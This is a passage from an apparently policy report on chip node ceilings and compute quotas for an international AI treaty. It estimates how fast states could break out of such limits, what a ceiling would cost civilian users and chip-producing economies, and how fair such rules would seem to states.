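| 16/14 nm | 10–23 | 9–12 months | Most phone, PC and server processors since about 2017 | Fairly easy with wafer samples |
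| 28 nm | 4–12 | 1–2 years | Nearly all such processors since about 2015; modern DRAM if the rule covers memory | Fairly easy with wafer samples |

### How long chipmakers take to change nodes

SMIC is the closest example of a chipmaker moving from 14 nm to 7 nm. *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (Shilov, 2019) dates the start of its 14 nm volume production to November 2019. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* puts the step at two years. However, those first 7 nm chips were for mining cryptocurrency and were easier to make than a phone processor because they had no dense on-chip memory. The phone processor followed in August 2023.

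| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| SMIC: 14 nm production to first 7 nm sales | 20–32 months |
| SMIC: 14 nm production to a 7 nm phone processor | 3 years 9 months |
| TSMC: 7 nm to 5 nm | about 2 years |
| TSMC: 5 nm to 3 nm | about 2½ years |
| Intel: 14 nm to 10 nm | about 5 years |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab: start of construction to volume production | about 3½ years |
| Intel's first High-NA EUV machine: shipment to completed assembly | about 4 months |

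These intervals understate how long each process takes to develop, because companies start work on one well before they sell chips made with the previous one. SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, before it had sold any N+1 chips.

In 2021, SMIC mainly lacked practice. CSIS heard from industry sources that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move from 14 nm to the next nodes. Once SMIC had the machines, it could also expand quickly. Its main 14 nm fab grew from 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 to 15,000 by the end of 2020.

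Experienced chipmakers can still be slow, though. Intel had more experience than almost anyone when it tried to make 10 nm chips with immersion scanners and heavy multipatterning. It planned to ship them in 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019.

Part of the delay is waiting for wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a wafer spends about 40 days in the fab at 28 nm, 60 at 14 or 10 nm, 80–85 at 7 nm, and perhaps 100 at 5 nm without EUV. Engineers who change an early step may wait almost three months to see the change's full effect on a finished chip. According to the trade site EMSNow, perfecting a process and raising its yield takes around 24 weeks, or about two production cycles at 7 nm.

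### Breakout times for three states

A state that had kept its immersion scanners and made 7 nm chips before could probably be making them again in 9 to 12 months.

| Stage | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange and test the machines, order masks | 2 months | Assumption |
| Run trial wafers and correct the process | 80 days to 24 weeks | One pass through the fab, or EMSNow's figure |
| Make the first production wafers | 80–85 days | Semiconductor Engineering |
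| Test and package the chips | 6 weeks | EMSNow's 26 weeks for a finished chip, minus 20 for the wafer |

At a 28 nm ceiling, the same state would also have to install more etching and deposition equipment. In Arizona, TSMC took about two years to get from moving in the first tools to volume production, which began in the last quarter of 2024, according to SemiWiki's copy of an earnings call. An experienced state adding tools to a working fab should be somewhat faster, so one to two years is a fair estimate.

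A state with idle EUV lines might need 8 to 11 months to produce finished chips. This assumes three months to restart the machines, 100 days for each pass through the fab, at most one trial pass, and six weeks for testing and packaging. EUV would shorten the passes, so a well-maintained line could be faster. TSMC already moves machines between processes, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that the company is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips. If owners had scrapped their EUV machines, the state would first have to revive or replace ASML and its suppliers, which would take years.

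For a state that had never run either kind of line, six years is close to a minimum. SMIC announced its two advanced fabs in 2017 and took until 2023 to produce a 7 nm phone processor, even though it could buy foreign machines and advice. CSIS's sources said in 2023 that all Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs. A state that had broken a treaty would probably lose its foreign suppliers, so a decade or more is plausible. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a new way of making AI chips without huge fabs is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

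The first two estimates would grow the longer the treaty lasted, as engineers retired or forgot details that nobody had written down. Foreign suppliers could also slow a breakout by refusing parts and service. McGuire (2025) told Congress that advanced Chinese fabs still rely on tools, components and servicing from American allies.

But a state can prepare before it openly leaves the treaty. The Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time for two years to replace American suppliers, and it began about three and a half years before the United States cut it off. Other governments would have the full 9 to 12 months to respond only if they noticed the first preparations.

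### A fab that converts a tenth of its capacity

In this illustrative example, a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month at a 16/14 nm ceiling and converts a tenth of its capacity to 7 nm. Its engineers have run a 7 nm process before, the state has kept the few extra tools they need, memory and packaging are available, and 30% of the new dies work. These assumptions don't come from a source.

1. A theoretical fab of this size has 50 lithography machines, 40 etching machines and 30 machines that deposit films from gas, according to a list from the University of California, Berkeley that Semiconductor Engineering reproduces. A tenth of that is five, four and three.
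2. Multipatterning at 7 nm takes twice as many deposition, etching and cleaning passes as at 16/14 nm. The converted line therefore makes about 2,500 wafers a month instead of 5,000. Lithography is not the limit, since five immersion scanners could expose about 8,000 wafers a month at 60 exposures each.
3. Each wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm². At a 30% yield, 24 of them work, which gives 60,000 dies a month, or 30,000 accelerators like Huawei's 910C.
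4. At 390 TFLOP/s per die, a month's output adds 23,400 petaFLOP/s.
5. The frontier training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 193,000 petaFLOP/s for 90 days at 40% utilization, so the line has to produce for about eight months.
6. The first accelerators arrive after 9 to 12 months, so the cluster is complete 17 to 20 months after the decision to convert.

CSIS estimated that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year from 35,000 7 nm wafers a month, even at low yields. That is also about 24 chips per wafer, which supports the third step. At a 15% yield, the pessimistic case in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, production would take twice as long, more than 16 months.

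A state that needed compute quickly would get more by keeping the line at 16/14 nm than by converting it to 7 nm. With a modern accelerator design and a 63% yield, the original 5,000 wafers would supply 32,000–72,000 petaFLOP/s a month, compared with 23,400 from the converted line. Conversion would give the state more compute only later, once it had raised the 7 nm yield to 63% and added enough machines to restore output to 5,000 wafers. It would then get 1.4 to 3.1 times as much compute as from the 16/14 nm line, and use less electricity.

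If the fab made only 16/14 nm accelerators, it could produce enough for the frontier cluster in 8 to 18 days. With 60 days in the fab and six weeks for testing and packaging, the total would be about four months, provided that the design and masks were ready. A 16/14 nm ceiling therefore gives up to a year's warning of 7 nm chips, but only about four months' warning of the chips for a frontier run. If the state has already accumulated enough legal accelerators, the ceiling gives no warning.

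The state also needs a data centre for the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took four months, and that the fastest planned build of one drawing a gigawatt would take 12. He therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement. Four months would be short under a node ceiling, because a departing state could have enough older chips for a cluster when the notice expired. The 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave more time to respond, if the state waited for the notice to expire.

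### Would consumers give up little except AI?

Advocates of dismantling advanced fabs argue that ordinary people would hardly notice the loss. For phones, that is roughly right under an EUV ban, since Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro is only about three years behind Android flagships. Ahmad and Wagner found that the graphics processors in the newest rival phones are about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the Kirin's, and that Arm's latest processor core is twice as fast as Huawei's best. Demanding games would run worse and batteries would drain sooner, but people would still have good phones.

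Lower ceilings would take more away from consumers. Apple's iPhone 6s, from 2015, used a 16/14 nm processor, and the iPhone 5s, from 2013, used a 28 nm one. Better designs would make new phones at these nodes faster than those models, but still far slower than today's phones.

The claim is weakest for servers, which consumers rely on indirectly. Judging by TSMC's figures, going back from 7 nm to 16 nm would nearly triple the power processors need for the same work, including work for banks, hospitals and video services. The extra power use would build up gradually as owners replaced worn-out machines. CSIS also lists 5G telecommunications and military weapons among the uses of 7 nm chips, and armed forces would probably demand exemptions that inspectors would find hard to check.

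Civilians could lose even more if careless drafting put memory under the same ceiling as logic, which would affect almost every computer and phone. OECD's *The chip landscape*, which sorts the world's fabs by process, finds that most capacity between 6 and 22 nm makes DRAM and NAND flash. Many microcontrollers, radio chips and power chips come from mature nodes and would be unaffected.

The revenue at stake is large. In 2024 TSMC earned 69% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nm and finer, including 52% from its 5 nm and 3 nm processes, which use EUV. The share for the whole chip industry is smaller, because many companies make only mature chips.

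Huawei's experience gives some idea of how a sudden loss of advanced chips can hurt a company. After the United States cut off its supply, Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. By early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. A treaty ceiling should hurt phone makers less because it would apply to all of them, whereas Huawei's customers could buy better phones from its rivals. Chipmakers would still lose sales as people kept their devices longer.

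The losses would fall mainly on a few economies. The table gives the OECD's figures for the three largest producers of each type of chip in September 2025, in millions of wafers a month. The figures are in 8-inch equivalents, so one 300 mm wafer counts as about 2.25 wafers. The OECD warns that its data are incomplete.

| Economy | Logic below 20 nm | Logic at 20 nm and above | DRAM and NAND |
|---|---|---|---|
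| Taiwan | 1.55 | 2.48 | – |
| United States | 0.84 | – | – |
| China | 0.39 | 4.23 | 2.37 |
| Japan | – | 1.24 | 2.21 |
| South Korea | – | – | 4.58 |

Taiwan would lose the most from a low ceiling on logic. The United States would lose much of the benefit of its new fabs, since companies have planned or begun building advanced logic capacity there for another 0.62 million wafers a month. South Korea would suffer most from limits on memory, because almost 80% of its capacity is between 6 and 22 nm. The Netherlands has few advanced fabs to lose, but an EUV ban would end ASML's largest business. China has less advanced logic to give up and leads the world in mature logic.

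### A node ceiling or a chip quota?

A quota on AI chips avoids most of this civilian cost. Phone and server processors could keep improving, and governments could adjust the quota each year. The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspectors could also check that a fab makes only authorized designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such inspections as combining human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

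The quota would have to limit total compute, because a limit on the number of chips would let compute rise as designs improved. The quota would also leave the most capable fabs running, and a state that broke out of the treaty could switch them from phone chips to accelerators without learning a new process.

Under a node ceiling, inspectors don't need to decide which chips are for AI, because every chip from a compliant fab is limited, including those that a state hides, smuggles or relabels. The ceiling also keeps some of its effect after a state withdraws, because the state's fabs need months to return to a better process, whereas a quota loses its effect as soon as the state ignores it.

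The two limits work better together than alone. The next table shows what a 50,000-wafer fab would have to divert from other products to make the chips for one frontier cluster in breach of a quota. It assumes a 63% yield in every case.

| Rule | Wafers needed | Share of a year's output | Clusters per month if the whole fab switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota, with 5 nm-class fabs still running | 4,900 | 0.8% | 10 |
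| Quota and a 16/14 nm ceiling | 13,000–31,000 | 2–5% | 1.6–3.8 |
| Quota and a 28 nm ceiling | 25,000–81,000 | 4–14% | 0.6–2 |

With a quota alone, the cheating fab could hide forbidden wafers among those for its phone chips. If it spread the diversion evenly over a year, inspectors would have to examine about 364 randomly chosen wafers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden wafer. A 28 nm ceiling would reduce that to between 21 and 70. A lower ceiling also slows total output in an open breakout, though the first chips would arrive sooner because wafers spend only 40 days in a 28 nm fab.

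A ceiling is much weaker without a quota. Taiwan's advanced logic capacity equals about 690,000 wafers of 300 mm a month. If its fabs moved to 16/14 nm and made only accelerators, they could supply at least 22 frontier clusters a month, subject to the supply of memory and electricity. If negotiators could agree on only one limit, the quota would be the better choice, because it would restrict AI compute directly. A ceiling would impose large costs on other users and still allow enough chips for frontier training.

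### The objection that a ceiling would be unequal

States are likely to refuse a ceiling that binds them but not their rivals. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to other members. India rejected that division, never signed the treaty, and built its own nuclear weapons. Some proposals for AI chips have a similar structure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict exports of the best chips to countries that did not comply with international safeguards. A country without advanced fabs might see this as an embargo by the countries that supply its chips.

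This affects whether states comply as well as whether they sign. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially if other members have no technical means of stopping them. A state that considered its limit unfair would also have a good excuse to leave.

The obvious reply is to set one ceiling for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an encouraging precedent because, as Scher and colleagues note, it made the strongest naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. It set the same maximum battleship size for every navy but allowed the United States and Britain a larger total tonnage than Japan. The unequal quota caused more trouble than the equal limit on each ship. Japan resented its smaller share, demanded equality, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

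A common node ceiling would still affect countries differently. If Taiwan and the United States merely switched off their EUV machines, they could return to 5 nm-class production in under a year, while China would have no experience running such a process. Beijing would so have reason to demand that owners destroy the machines. Under a 28 nm ceiling, Washington would worry about China, which has about 1.7 times as much mature logic capacity as Taiwan and could make more of the permitted accelerators. Washington would probably also insist on a compute quota, and the two governments would then have to agree on each country's share.
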